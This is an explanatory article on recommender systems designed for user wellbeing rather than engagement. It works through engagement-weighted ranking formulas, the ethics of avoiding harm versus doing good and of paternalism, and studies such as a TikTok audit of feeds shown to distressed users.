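# Recommender systems designed for user wellbeing rather than engagement

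## How engagement ranking works and why it can diverge from wellbeing

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items, such as videos, posts or accounts, for each user. These systems fill the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and pick songs, films and news stories. Most large platforms order items mainly by predicted engagement, which is how likely a person is to click, like, comment on or keep watching each one. Designers can instead aim for wellbeing, which is how a person feels and functions. Researchers measure it by asking people or with validated scales. To support wellbeing, designers might demote content likely to make someone feel or function worse (in medical ethics, non-maleficence) or offer content that helps (beneficence). The choice between engagement and wellbeing matters most when a person's searches or viewing suggest distress, because content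 that holds a frightened person's attention may not reduce their fear.

The earliest recommender systems relied on people's stated opinions. GroupLens, a mid-1990s system for the discussion forum Usenet, asked readers to rate posts with a single keystroke, and Netflix asked for star ratings. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop of researchers and platform staff, reports that getting people to rate everything they read or watched was hard. Designers turned instead to things people did anyway, such as clicking and buying, and by the mid-2000s Google News was choosing stories based on each reader's click history.

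### How a score sets the order

A large platform may hold billions of items, far too many to examine closely each time someone opens the app. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual process for choosing among them. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter then picks out candidates that might suit the person, typically a few hundred to a few thousand. A slower model scores each candidate, and the highest-scoring items go to the top. Many systems finish with re-ranking, which compares the leading items with one another and reorders them, for instance so that one topic doesn't fill the screen.

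X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so outsiders can follow these steps in a real product. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version and found that it gathers some 1,700 candidate posts and predicts 15 kinds of engagement for each. The notes that X (2026) released with newer code also list 15 actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering on a post, blocking its author and reporting it. The score is a weighted sum:

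score = weight₁ × P(action₁) + weight₂ × P(action₂) + …

P is the probability that this person will take that action on this item. The model estimates it largely from past behaviour. The company chooses the weights, which set how much each action counts.

A hypothetical video feed ranks videos by the score 1 × P(like) + 4 × P(comment) + 2 × P(watch to the end). The two candidates for the top place are a distressing clip and a video of practical advice.

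| Item | Like | Comment | Watch to the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressing clip | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 | 4 × 0.10 = 0.40 | 2 × 0.70 = 1.40 | 1.85 |
| Practical advice | 1 × 0.20 = 0.20 | 4 × 0.03 = 0.12 | 2 × 0.50 = 1.00 | 1.32 |

The distressing clip ranks first, although the viewer is four times as likely to like the advice. This can happen even if nobody at the company prefers distressing clips. If watch time had zero weight, the clip would still lead, 0.45 to 0.32, because it gets more comments. Raising the weight on likes above about 4.5 would put the advice first, but changing either of the other two weights alone would not.

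Real weights are mostly secret. The code Bekavac and Mayer read contains 30 weights, all set to a default of zero, and the release omits the values in use. They cite a 2023 blog post reporting that a reply then counted 27 times as much as a like. Replacing 4 with 27 in the invented formula would widen the clip's lead from 0.53 to 2.14. Weights can also be negative. X subtracts points for predicted blocks, mutes and reports, and predicted negative feedback had a high weight in the formula Twitter released in 2023, according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* This offers some protection if people who dislike a post tend to give such feedback. TikTok's formula, as given in *What Makes TikTok Tick*, has the same form as the invented one, with terms for likes, comments, playing time and whether the person plays the video at all.

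Search ranking differs from feed ranking mainly in that it starts with a query, an explicit statement of what the person is looking for. Results also tend to vary much less between people than feeds do. The system still has to find candidates that match the query and put them in order. It can order them using predicted clicks, along with how well they match the words and judgements of their quality. Google, for example, pays human raters to label search content. A query is better evidence of what someone wants than a viewing history, but a nursing student and someone in danger could both search for "overdose".

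### Behaviour as evidence of value

There is a good case for ranking by engagement. Stray and colleagues define engagement signals as behaviour that designers choose because they think it goes along with value to someone. It often does, since people tend to finish songs they enjoy and reply to friends they care about. Behavioural data are also easy to collect because people generate them just by using the product, and platforms have many orders of magnitude more of them than of survey answers.

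People also use engagement-ranked feeds more. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on public evidence and the experience of staff from seven platforms, describes 2020 experiments that gave some users a roughly chronological feed. Over three months, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, though the ordinary feeds in that comparison used measures of quality as well as engagement. Personalised ranking can also improve users' economic welfare. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised ranking left users substantially better off than a bestseller list did, though the gains were uneven.

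Time spent is itself behaviour, however, so it can't show whether behaviour is a good guide to what people value. Researchers have to ask them. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They mixed the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, and asked about each tweet. People wanted to see the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the answers). But they wanted to see the political tweets chosen by the engagement ranking less than the recent political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations.

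Engagement can diverge from wellbeing partly because people take the same action for different reasons. Watch time is the same whether a person finishes a video because they enjoy it, because it scares them or because they want to check whether it is true. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) imagines someone who spends two weeks reading and watching everything about a serious illness while a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and the person moves on, but the feed may keep showing them content about the illness.

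Across four studies with 1,145 people, Kelly and Sharot (2024), in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, found that seeking out more negative information worsened mental health, and that poorer mental health led people to seek out more of it. A person's viewing history therefore partly reflects their mental health at the time. In *The Journey of Engaging With Web-Based Self-Harm and Suicide Content*, a small qualitative study, all 14 participants kept engaging with such material after their first encounter, including those who had found it a negative experience. Some of this engagement was a search for support, and most participants said that different content met different needs depending on their state of mind. A log of return visits would show steady interest regardless of those needs or whether the experience was negative.

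A ranking formula that rewards minutes watched does not distinguish habitual from purposeful use. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week and asked about regret after 1,445 social media sessions. Staying longer than intended predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did, and the apparent effect of length fell by half once the analysis included both. The sample is small and young, but the result fits a much larger study that they review, in which Lukoff and colleagues looked at 86,402 sessions of app use. Duration did not predict how meaningful or problematic a session felt, but whether the person had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit did.

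Temptation can also make engagement diverge from wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 young Americans who said they wanted reliable news but often engaged with poor sources. They excluded people without this gap, so their interviews help explain it but can't show how common it is.

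Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a formal model of temptation in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They begin with a host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a party guest has emptied. The host cannot tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves chips or hopes someone will take the bowl away. In the model, a person's impulsive side continues to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. A reflective side weighs staying against the other things the person could be doing, and only its gains count as the person's welfare.

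Suppose someone wants five videos on an average visit. Each is worth 1.5 units to them, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth 1, so the five videos bring a net gain of 2.5. Suppose also that each video has a probability p of leading the person to watch another even after they have had enough. That adds p/(1 − p) unwanted videos on average, each wasting time worth 1 unit.

- With p at 1/2, the visit runs to six videos and the net gain is 1.5.
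- If the platform finds more gripping videos and p rises to 2/3, the visit lengthens to seven and the gain shrinks to 0.5.
- If p stays at 1/2 and the platform finds videos good enough that the person wants six, the visit also lengthens to seven, but the gain rises to 2.

Both changes would look equally successful in an experiment that tracks session length. If p rises to 3/4, the expected gain becomes negative and the reflective side stops opening the app. This is how the model explains why heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

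The platform in this model wants its users to be happy, but it mistakenly treats what people do as what they want. Removing the profit motive would therefore not fix the problem by itself. The model also does not support the view that engagement is bad. People engage with some content because they value it, and the platform is right to show them more of it. However, the platform cannot tell from behaviour alone whether people value a piece of content or consume it against their own wishes, so some designers add predicted survey answers to the ranking score.

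### Mood, life satisfaction and symptoms

Stray and colleagues note that researchers have little consensus on how to define wellbeing. Three parts of it matter most here. Momentary mood is how a person feels now, which a researcher can ask about straight after a video. Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of their life as a whole; one standard questionnaire asks how far people agree that the conditions of their life are excellent. Symptoms are signs of a mental health problem, such as poor sleep, hopelessness or thoughts of self-harm, and clinical questionnaires usually ask how often they have occurred over the past week or two.

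Mood, life satisfaction and mental health symptoms can change independently because they cover different periods of time and respond to different things. A funny clip may lift someone's mood for ten minutes without improving their insomnia. Someone who loses a job may judge their life much more harshly without developing any symptoms of depression. Talking through a painful memory in treatment may lower someone's mood for an afternoon but still contribute to fewer symptoms two months later. A feed that maximised mood after each item would tend to leave out content that is upsetting at first but helps later.

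Engagement ranking can improve one aspect of mood while worsening others. In the audit by Milli and colleagues, engagement-ranked tweets made readers feel happier (by 0.12 standard deviations) but also angrier (0.27), more anxious (0.12) and sadder (0.09). A company that asked readers only about happiness would have recorded an improvement and missed the other effects.

### Four levels of outcome

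Studies of redesigned feeds and search pages measure very different outcomes, which can be grouped into four levels. Suppose a platform starts placing a breathing exercise near the top of the feed for people who seem anxious.

| Outcome level | What a study might measure | Why the next level may not follow |
|---|---|---|
| What the system shows | The exercise appears among the first ten items | People scroll past it |
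| What people click | More people open the exercise | They open it by accident or out of curiosity, and leave |
| What help people use | More people complete the exercise, or call a helpline | The help doesn't suit them, or the line is busy |
| How people fare | Anxiety scores a month later, against a similar group without the change | |

Fewer people also remain at each step between seeing a recommendation and benefiting from it. For example, 10,000 people might see the exercise, 500 open it, 100 finish it and 40 be clearly less anxious a month later than they would otherwise have been. Even if each of those 40 improved by a full standard deviation, which is a large change, the average across all 10,000 would improve by only 0.004 standard deviations, far too little for an ordinary experiment to detect. The platform could therefore truthfully report a large rise in clicks even if a researcher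 found no measurable effect on wellbeing.

Timing causes another problem at the last level. People often look for help when they feel worst, and many would feel somewhat better a few weeks later whatever they did. Without a comparison group, a fall in anxiety among those who used the exercise is therefore weak evidence that it helped.

Removing harmful content from a feed may spare people distress even if they don't click on anything or use any help, and engagement may fall as a result. A drop in clicks is therefore weak evidence that a design has failed. A change can also improve a narrow outcome tied to the product without improving general wellbeing. An internal study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that when Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison (feeling worse about oneself after seeing other people's posts) fell by 2%, but general measures of wellbeing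 did not change.

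## Avoiding harm and doing good as design aims

A company that wants its feed to serve wellbeing can try to stop harming users, and it can also try to benefit them. Medical ethics treats these as separate duties. Non-maleficence is the duty not to cause harm, so a surgeon must not operate with dirty instruments. Beneficence is the duty to do good, so the surgeon should also treat the wound. Most moral philosophers accept both duties, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*. Non-maleficence prohibits certain acts towards everyone alike, while beneficence requires action, is usually more demanding, and leaves people some choice about whom to help.

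### Vasan and Johansen's argument

Nina Vasan and Sara Johansen, psychiatrists at Brainstorm, a Stanford lab that helps companies design products for mental health, applied these principles to social media in a 2021 seminar. Stanford HAI's *A Psychiatrist’s Perspective on Social Media Algorithms and Mental Health* (2021) summarises their case. Platforms were already filtering hostile comments, banning communities that post harmful content and showing helplines to people who searched for suicide or self-harm. Vasan and Johansen argued that most such safeguards follow non-maleficence, and that platforms should also consider beneficence. Their example was Pinterest's compassionate search, which offers therapeutic exercises to people who search for terms related to depression. In the seminar abstract, in Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Nina Vasan and Sara Johansen* (2021), they also wanted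 designers to ask how and for whom a measure helps, as well as whether it does.

Both psychiatrists had consulted for TikTok, and Vasan had also consulted for Pinterest and Instagram. Vasan's lab had helped to create the Pinterest feature. They therefore had professional reasons to believe that platforms can do good, and their example shows what beneficence might look like but not that it works. Johansen did say, though her clients may not have wanted to hear it, that making apps less addictive "is going to come at a loss of some growth" and that companies should do it anyway because it is right. That loss comes mainly from changing the feed. A company could add exercises to a few search pages with very little drop in use.

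There is also a technical argument for a positive aim. Stray and colleagues point out that a recommender needs something to optimise, and a rule against promoting false news does not determine which true stories it should show. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified ranking formula that illustrates the problem. It subtracts points for probable fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait, but adds points only for likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Such a formula would rank a thoughtful account of recovering from depression against a prank video purely on engagement, provided that neither incurred a penalty.

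### Where a helpline notice falls

In their examples, Vasan and Johansen put helpline notices among the existing safeguards and coping exercises under beneficence. Many ethicists would put both under beneficence, because they take it to include preventing and removing harm. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review of the ethics of therapy chatbots, likewise discusses responses to suicidal users under beneficence. The Belmont Report, which has guided American research on human subjects since 1978, goes further and makes "do no harm" itself a rule of beneficence. If preventing harm counts as doing good, platforms were already doing more good in 2021 than the two psychiatrists' summary implies.

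Whether a design aim counts as avoiding harm or doing good affects what a company owes its users. The philosopher Bernard Gert held that people have a general obligation not to cause harm, but that helping others, even by preventing harm to them, is only an ideal unless a particular role requires it. On his view, a platform must not recommend self-harm videos to users, but it may choose not to show them a helpline unless the role of running a platform carries a duty to provide one.

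Asking whether the platform contributed to the danger can settle many cases. If a feed recommends posts encouraging self-harm to someone who never looked for them, the company is helping to cause any harm that follows, and stopping those recommendations is non-maleficence. If someone who is already suicidal opens a search page, the danger came from elsewhere, and showing a helpline notice is closer to a rescue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an influential test for when people are obliged to rescue a stranger. The stranger must be at risk of a serious loss, and the help must be necessary, likely to work, and not much of a burden on the rescuer. A helpline notice easily meets the risk and burden conditions. Evidence is needed to determine whether it is necessary and likely to work, since some people who see the notice already know the number and have decided not to call.

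Designers can more simply sort measures by whether the system withholds or offers something. A helpline notice then counts as doing good, although its purpose is to prevent harm.

| Measure | Main aim | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Removing posts that encourage self-harm | Avoiding harm | Moderators delete a recovery story that describes past self-harm |
| Demoting such posts | Avoiding harm | A person loses sight of peers they rely on |
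| Blocking a search | Avoiding harm | Someone looking for advice finds an empty page |
| Showing a helpline | Doing good, by preventing harm | The notice reaches someone who had a bad experience with that helpline |
| Offering a coping exercise | Doing good, by relieving distress | Someone who needs urgent care gets a breathing exercise |
| Boosting recovery stories | Doing good, by giving hope or practical ideas | A story makes the viewer feel that they are failing to recover |

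Platforms can combine the aims of avoiding harm and doing good, for instance by blocking the results of a search and showing a helpline instead. Each part needs its own justification, because evidence that the blocked results were dangerous is not evidence that the helpline helps.

### Errors, evidence and consent

When a system wrongly withholds a post, the person seldom finds out, so they can't complain, and the company may record only a fall in harmful views. The interviews in *The Journey of Engaging With Web-Based Self-Harm and Suicide Content* suggest that this error could be common, because some participants engaged with such material to look for support. An unneeded offer of help is easier to notice, and the person can scroll past it, though they may resent the suggestion that they seem unwell.

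The two aims also need different evidence. To justify demoting a type of post, a company has to show that it is likely to harm some people, but not that whatever replaces it is good for them. Moderate evidence may be enough to keep a post out of one vulnerable person's recommendations, where thousands of other posts could take its place. Removing the post for everyone should require stronger evidence, because its author loses the whole audience and other readers may have valued it. To justify boosting a recovery story, the company has to show that vulnerable people do better with it than with what they would otherwise have seen. The Belmont Report asks researchers to set out the risks, the benefits and any other ways of obtaining those benefits before an ethics committee approves a study. A platform could prepare the same analysis for each help prompt.

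Whether a platform needs a user's consent depends more on what the user has asked for than on whether the measure is meant to avoid harm or do good. A company doesn't need permission to stop recommending harmful posts that nobody requested, but it needs a much better reason to refuse an explicit request. Stray and colleagues give the example of a platform that can infer that a user has an eating disorder. They ask whether it is reasonable, or even obligatory, to override the user's stated wish to see dieting videos if research shows that these lead to bad outcomes for such people, and they leave the question open.

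A platform needs little consent to offer help beside search results, since the person typed the query and can ignore the offer. It needs more if the offer is based on a guess about someone's mental health, because making the guess is itself intrusive. Stray and colleagues note that privacy may be a reason not to infer that someone has a disease, even where early help would be useful, and suggest letting users decide whether platforms may make such inferences. Docherty and Biega (2022), in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being*, add that a platform might need to collect intimate data about people's offline lives to model their wellbeing accurately. Trying to do good can therefore require more surveillance than a rule against recommending certain posts to anyone.

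### Relief from suffering and flourishing

Psychology has had a similar debate. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the field concentrated on diagnosing and treating mental illness for most of the twentieth century. Around 2000, Seligman and Csikszentmihalyi helped launch positive psychology, which studies what makes a life go well, including purpose, character and close relationships. Its premise is that relieving suffering is not the same as helping someone flourish. A person whose depression has been successfully treated may still lack friends or anything they care about doing.

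Kim, Pyle and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning New Futures of Positive Social Technology*, apply this to social platforms. They cite decades of research showing that raising people's life satisfaction takes more than removing negative feelings, and they want designers to look for new ways to connect people as well as repair existing platforms. *Beyond Likes* (2025) describes a working example, a system that gives feedback on social media posts based on positive psychology. It draws partly on a model with five elements: positive emotion, engagement (meaning absorption in an activity, not clicks), relationships, meaning and accomplishment.

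The parallel supports Vasan and Johansen only in part. It explains why a feed with all the harmful posts removed may still not benefit anyone. But their main example, exercises for people who search about depression, belongs to the older tradition of relieving suffering. A platform can offer that sort of help without deciding what a good life is, because it is much easier to agree that someone having a panic attack wants it to stop. Researchers are far from agreeing on what a good life is. Docherty and Biega cite a review that found 45 versions of eudaimonic wellbeing (roughly, living well as opposed to feeling good), with 63 different measures.

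Laukkonen and colleagues, writing about AI models in general, accept that avoiding harm is easier to measure and easier to justify to people with different values. That may be one reason platforms started with avoiding harm. They also cite studies in which methods from positive psychology reduced psychiatric symptoms, so promoting flourishing may sometimes relieve suffering too. Those studies did not test feeds, however, so they give more reason to try feeds designed to promote flourishing than to expect them to work.

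### Paternalism

The most familiar objection to these aims is that a company should not decide what is good for its users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines paternalism as intentionally overriding someone's known preferences or choices to benefit them or protect them from harm. Blocking a search clearly overrides a user's choice, but showing a help prompt that people can scroll past does not. Demoting a post is in between, since users can still find it but probably don't know that the feed has moved it.

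Philosophers disagree about whether paternalism is ever justified, but hardly anyone would defend it unless at least four conditions hold:

- The person risks a substantial and preventable harm, or the loss of a substantial benefit.
- The action is very likely to prevent that.
- Its expected benefits outweigh its risks.
- No option that restricts the person less would do the job.

Blocking searches for suicide methods might pass, if there is good evidence that it prevents deaths and that showing a helpline above the results would not be enough. Hiding sad songs from someone who has had a bad week fails the first condition.

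Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised the idea of nudging, would argue that institutions can steer people towards things they already value and still leave them free to choose otherwise. But it is hard to know what people value. An informed person's choices are normally the best evidence, so a company that claims to know better needs evidence for that claim.

Brown's better answer is that much of what people do on a feed is barely a choice. Someone who lingers for a few seconds on a flashy video has hardly decided to watch it. Brown borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what people want and what they want to want, and argues that engagement ranking already works against what they want to want. As evidence that people want more restraint than they manage, he cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that let participants set hard-to-override limits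 on their phone use. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. An engagement-ranked feed is therefore not a neutral starting point that wellbeing design disturbs.

This refutes the idea that leaving the feed alone respects people's choices. But as Brown recognises, it doesn't justify the company substituting its own judgement for theirs. He wants platforms to ask people what they want, give them control over what they see and explain why each item appears. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly distinguish "consented guidance", where a person authorises a system to help with their own goals, from "technocratic imposition".

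Most people never touch the controls, so the company's default will decide what they see. Stray and colleagues report that many people don't know the controls exist or don't see the point of them. They also describe an experiment in which people were more satisfied when they had controls, even though the controls had random effects. *Position* (2026), a paper on designing chatbots for wellbeing, also concedes that opt-in design does not remove all paternalism. Someone in a crisis may be especially unlikely to look through a settings menu. When a platform acts for people who haven't chosen, the four conditions are a reasonable guide, and they favour offering help over blocking content whenever an offer would be enough.

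### Clinical help and the business model

Platforms that offer therapeutic exercises also risk acting as clinicians without a clinician's knowledge of the patient. A psychiatrist can ask questions, learn someone's history and change the treatment if they get worse, while a recommender may have only three searches and an evening's viewing to go on. *Ethical Decision-Making Guidelines for Mental Health Clinicians* describes the ethical codes of the mental health professions as pairing the promotion of wellbeing with a duty to minimise interventions and abuses of power that may cause harm, and a company could easily adopt the aim of promoting wellbeing but neglect that duty.

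Vasan replies that many people get no care at all. In an email quoted in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford’s Brainstorm lab works with Pinterest* (2019), she named stigma, limited access to services and the difficulty of fitting help into daily life as the biggest barriers. She estimated that at least 100 million of Pinterest's more than 300 million users would benefit from some mental health help. She also wrote that such products need "scientific rigor" and a thorough understanding of clinical medicine. Her estimate of need does not show how many people an exercise on Pinterest would help.

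The reply is convincing for things that people can safely use without a clinician, such as a list of helplines or a short breathing exercise, but much less convincing for decisions that depend on someone's condition, such as whether a person recovering from anorexia is ready for another patient's story. Designers who want to offer more could build a separate service that people choose to join, such as the enclosed social network for young people with mental ill-health that *Moderated Online Social Therapy* describes.

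Docherty and Biega argue, more fundamentally, that work on digital wellbeing tends to treat distress as a matter of individual habits, when much of it comes from poverty, discrimination, family stress and companies that profit from people's attention. They write that expecting healthier app use to solve this is like "expecting a band-aid to heal a broken leg". *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News* (2026), a large study of how seeing news on social media affects people, similarly finds a basic tension between users' wellbeing and platforms' incentives. A company can add a calming exercise to its search page without changing the feed that upset the person.

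The complaint has less force against changes to the feed itself, because these put the burden on the company. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) notes that much earlier work gave individuals browser extensions and other tools for managing their own use. Some researchers have called for redesigning the platforms instead. Docherty and Biega don't reject partial remedies, either. They discuss harm reduction and design with users' participation as alternatives to invasive modelling, and add that some products may be too risky to build. Someone desperate about paying rent may still urgently need to talk to a person on a helpline, even though the call won't solve the money problem.

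Theories of business ethics differ on whether a company must accept the loss of growth that Johansen predicted. Those who think managers answer only to shareholders would say that it need not do good at a loss. Stakeholder theorists, who hold that managers also have obligations to customers and others the business affects, would often disagree. The shareholder argument is weaker when the feed itself causes harm, since even Gert, who recognised no general duty to help, thought that everyone has a duty not to cause harm.

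## What feeds show to people in distress

Someone who searches for help with depression can't tell from their own feed how it was affected by the words they used or by watching the videos that followed. Researchers can test this with an audit, running accounts that differ only in those respects and comparing the recommendations. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) uses this method to test whether TikTok's recommendations differ between people who ask for help and people who only express distress.

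### An audit of TikTok

The researchers opened 30 TikTok accounts with US internet addresses and ran them from 1 to 7 January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts searched for "I feel depressed and lonely" and "why do I feel so lonely and empty?". The other half searched for "depression help" and "mental health advice". Each account watched seven videos after each search and never searched again. Software then scrolled through 40 videos a day on the For You page, the app's main recommended feed, and a language model classified each video from a screenshot as concerning mental health or not.

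Each half was split into three groups of five accounts, and each group followed a different viewing rule. Engaged accounts watched mental health videos for about 32 seconds and skipped everything else after about seven. Avoidant accounts did the reverse, and passive accounts watched every video for six to eight seconds. No account liked a video or followed anyone, so after the first day the platform had little information about them except watch time.

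All the groups began the week with roughly a third of their videos touching on mental health. The engaged accounts' share then rose over several days, while the others' fell sharply on the second day and stayed low. The averages for the whole week, across 8,727 videos, were as follows:

| Viewing rule | First-day search | Mental health videos | Potentially harmful videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Distress | 45% | 27% |
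| Engaged | Help | 45% | 18% |
| Passive | Distress | 20% | 19% |
| Passive | Help | 16% | 13% |
| Avoidant | Distress | 13% | 12% |
| Avoidant | Help | 11% | 9% |

The amount of mental health content the accounts received depended far more on what they watched than on what they had searched for. The search wording mainly changed the mix of harmful and supportive videos. Out of 40 videos, an engaged account that had searched in words of distress saw about 11 potentially harmful ones, compared with about seven for one that had searched for help. The accounts that had searched for help received more supportive videos than harmful ones, and the reverse was true for those that had expressed distress.

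"Potentially harmful" here covers suicide and self-harm content, misinformation, videos that encourage people to diagnose themselves, and "toxic positivity", meaning relentless cheerfulness that dismisses real illness. Toxic positivity and self-diagnosis were the most common kinds, but suicide and self-harm content was only slightly less common. In every group, almost every day's viewing included at least one potentially harmful video.

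The paper's appendix also gives the share of harmful videos on the For You page alone, which is 42% and 43% for the engaged accounts. These figures and the table's cannot both be right, because search results made up only about 5% of the videos. The appendix figures would also mean that almost none of the videos were the supportive ones that Jamie and colleagues describe. The table's lower figures fit the rest of the paper better. If the higher ones are correct, asking for help did not reduce harmful content at all for people who kept watching.

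The labelling is the audit's weakest part. The researchers compared the model's labels with one person's labels for a random sample of 100 videos. They scored the model using F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged videos that were flagged correctly) and recall (the share of true cases the model found). F1 was 77% for mental health content but only about 64% for both harmful and supportive content. Jamie and colleagues argue that similar errors in every group should not affect comparisons between groups.

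That is a fair defence of the gap between engaged and avoidant accounts, but not of the low figures. In the checked sample, the model found every mental health video, but 37% of the videos it flagged were about something else. It flagged a quarter of all videos in the audit, so if the same error rate held there, it wrongly flagged about one in nine of the videos on other subjects. In a feed with no mental health content, it would therefore have flagged about 11% of videos, roughly the figure for the avoidant accounts. The same correction would lower the engaged accounts' 45% only to about 38%. These are rough estimates from a small sample, but they weaken the researchers' conclusion that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed. To establish that, they would also have needed new accounts that never searched for mental health.

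The audit shows how TikTok's recommendations responded to a pattern of attention, but not how many distressed people pay attention in that way. Its four search phrases can't represent everything a distressed person might type. Its accounts followed viewing rules, which people don't, and they were new, so they lacked the years of history that shape most people's feeds.

Reports on real teenagers suggest that many see self-harm content without looking for it. *Feed recommendations are the most common way teens encounter self-harm content* (Hedrih, 2026) describes research in which about one in three English secondary school students had come across such content online in the past month. Most had never looked for it, and it typically appeared in their feeds. *Algoritmos de redes sociales empujan a adolescentes hacia contenido cada vez más* (Villegas, 2026) describes how a Mexican investigation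 by the 5Rights Foundation, Revealing Reality and the country's public health institute also found that feeds can quickly lead teenagers to material about depression and self-harm.

### Whether content changes mood or reflects it

A feed full of sad videos might make someone sadder, or it might just reflect that sad people watch sad videos. Kelly and Sharot tried to separate these two explanations in two studies of web browsing. In the first, 287 people browsed for 20 minutes a day over five days and shared their browsing histories. In the second, 447 people did the same in one half-hour session. The researchers scored each page by the percentage of its words that a standard word list rates as very negative, such as "despise" and "danger". Participants also completed nine questionnaires on symptoms, including those of depression, anxiety and eating disorders, and many rated their mood just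 before and after browsing.

People who read more negative pages had worse symptoms, but the correlations were weak (0.13 and 0.14), so negative reading accounted for less than 2% of the differences in symptoms between people. People who felt worse beforehand then read slightly more negative pages (standardised coefficients of −0.08 and −0.10). Those who read more negative pages also felt slightly worse afterwards, even allowing for how they had felt at the start (−0.04 and −0.09). Positive words were not consistently related to symptoms or mood.

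To get stronger evidence about cause, the researchers assigned 55 people two very negative pages to read and 47 people two neutral ones. The negative pages clearly lowered mood (β = −0.50), and which pages people read explained about 15% of the variation in later mood that earlier mood, age and gender did not. Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes. Very negative words made up 3.4% of the text chosen by people who had read the negative pages and 2.6% for those who had read the neutral ones, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations.

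The first result is good evidence that reading affects mood, at least for a few minutes. The second is less clear, because people who had just read something alarming may have looked for more about it out of curiosity or worry, whatever their mood. Kelly and Sharot also recruited the two groups within 35 minutes of each other using identical advertisements, rather than assigning people at random. This makes large differences between the groups unlikely, but random assignment would have been better. The experiment measured mood rather than symptoms, so it does not show that a month of negative reading causes depression.

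The researchers then tested a remedy. They showed 109 people Google results, with one positive, one neutral and one negative webpage for each topic. About half the participants also saw a scale beside each result, with an arrow showing where the page fell between "feel worse" and "feel better". People who saw these labels chose fewer negative pages (β = −0.33), but the labels explained only about 4% of the variation in those choices, and the difference was barely statistically significant. They also chose more positive pages, but that difference narrowly missed significance. Again, the researchers did not randomise the groups.

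In a follow-up, all 200 participants saw the labels. They chose positive pages 48% of the time and negative ones 24% of the time, and felt somewhat better after the more positive choices (β = 0.09). The label test is evidence about what people click, but it only suggests that labels improve mood, because the follow-up had no unlabelled group. People might have chosen the same pages without labels, and a label promising that a page will make them feel better may itself influence how they answer a question about mood a minute later.

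Kelly and Sharot have built a browser plug-in that scores a web page's emotional tone, how useful it is for taking action, and how much it adds to the reader's knowledge. They don't recommend labelling pages by emotional tone only, because an upsetting page about smoking and cancer may save a reader's life.

These studies concern pages that people chose, and they exclude much of social media because the researchers could not read text behind a login. The researchers suspect that recommender systems strengthen the cycle by learning from choices made in a low mood, but they did not test this. Longer-term evidence mostly concerns how people use social media, not what they see there. In *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, Dolan (2026) describes a five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents. Compulsive use and depressive symptoms appeared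 to reinforce each other in the middle teens, especially among girls, but there was no similar cycle with anxiety.

### How people describe their own feeds

Interviews can reveal what a video meant to the person watching it, which an audit or a word count would miss. For *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing* (2026), Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues talked to 27 people aged 14 to 19 in the UK about screenshots from their TikTok or Instagram recommendations. Several valued mental health content. An 18-year-old said that when she was struggling and shut in her room, it helped to see that other people felt the same.

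One participant had found self-harm content validating at 13. Looking back, they thought it had been harmful, and they were upset that it kept appearing years later. A 17-year-old recalled liking posts about self-harm and eating disorders and following the people who made them because she wanted to be like them. Now she would scroll past such posts or press "not interested". If a platform had asked either of them at the time whether they wanted these posts, they might well have said yes.

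Content can also change while a person's interest appears to stay the same. Another 18-year-old enjoyed a trend in which people decorated old self-harm scars to a Taylor Swift song, and she kept interacting with it until the videos began to include fresh wounds. Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, found the same drift in interviews with 17 young British women who had experience of disordered eating. One believed that liking a single recovery video had led to a stream of videos about disordered eating that she couldn't stop. Genuine recovery content could also do harm. Another woman compared herself with people who were recovering faster, felt she wasn't trying hard enough, and ended up looking at accounts that made her worse.

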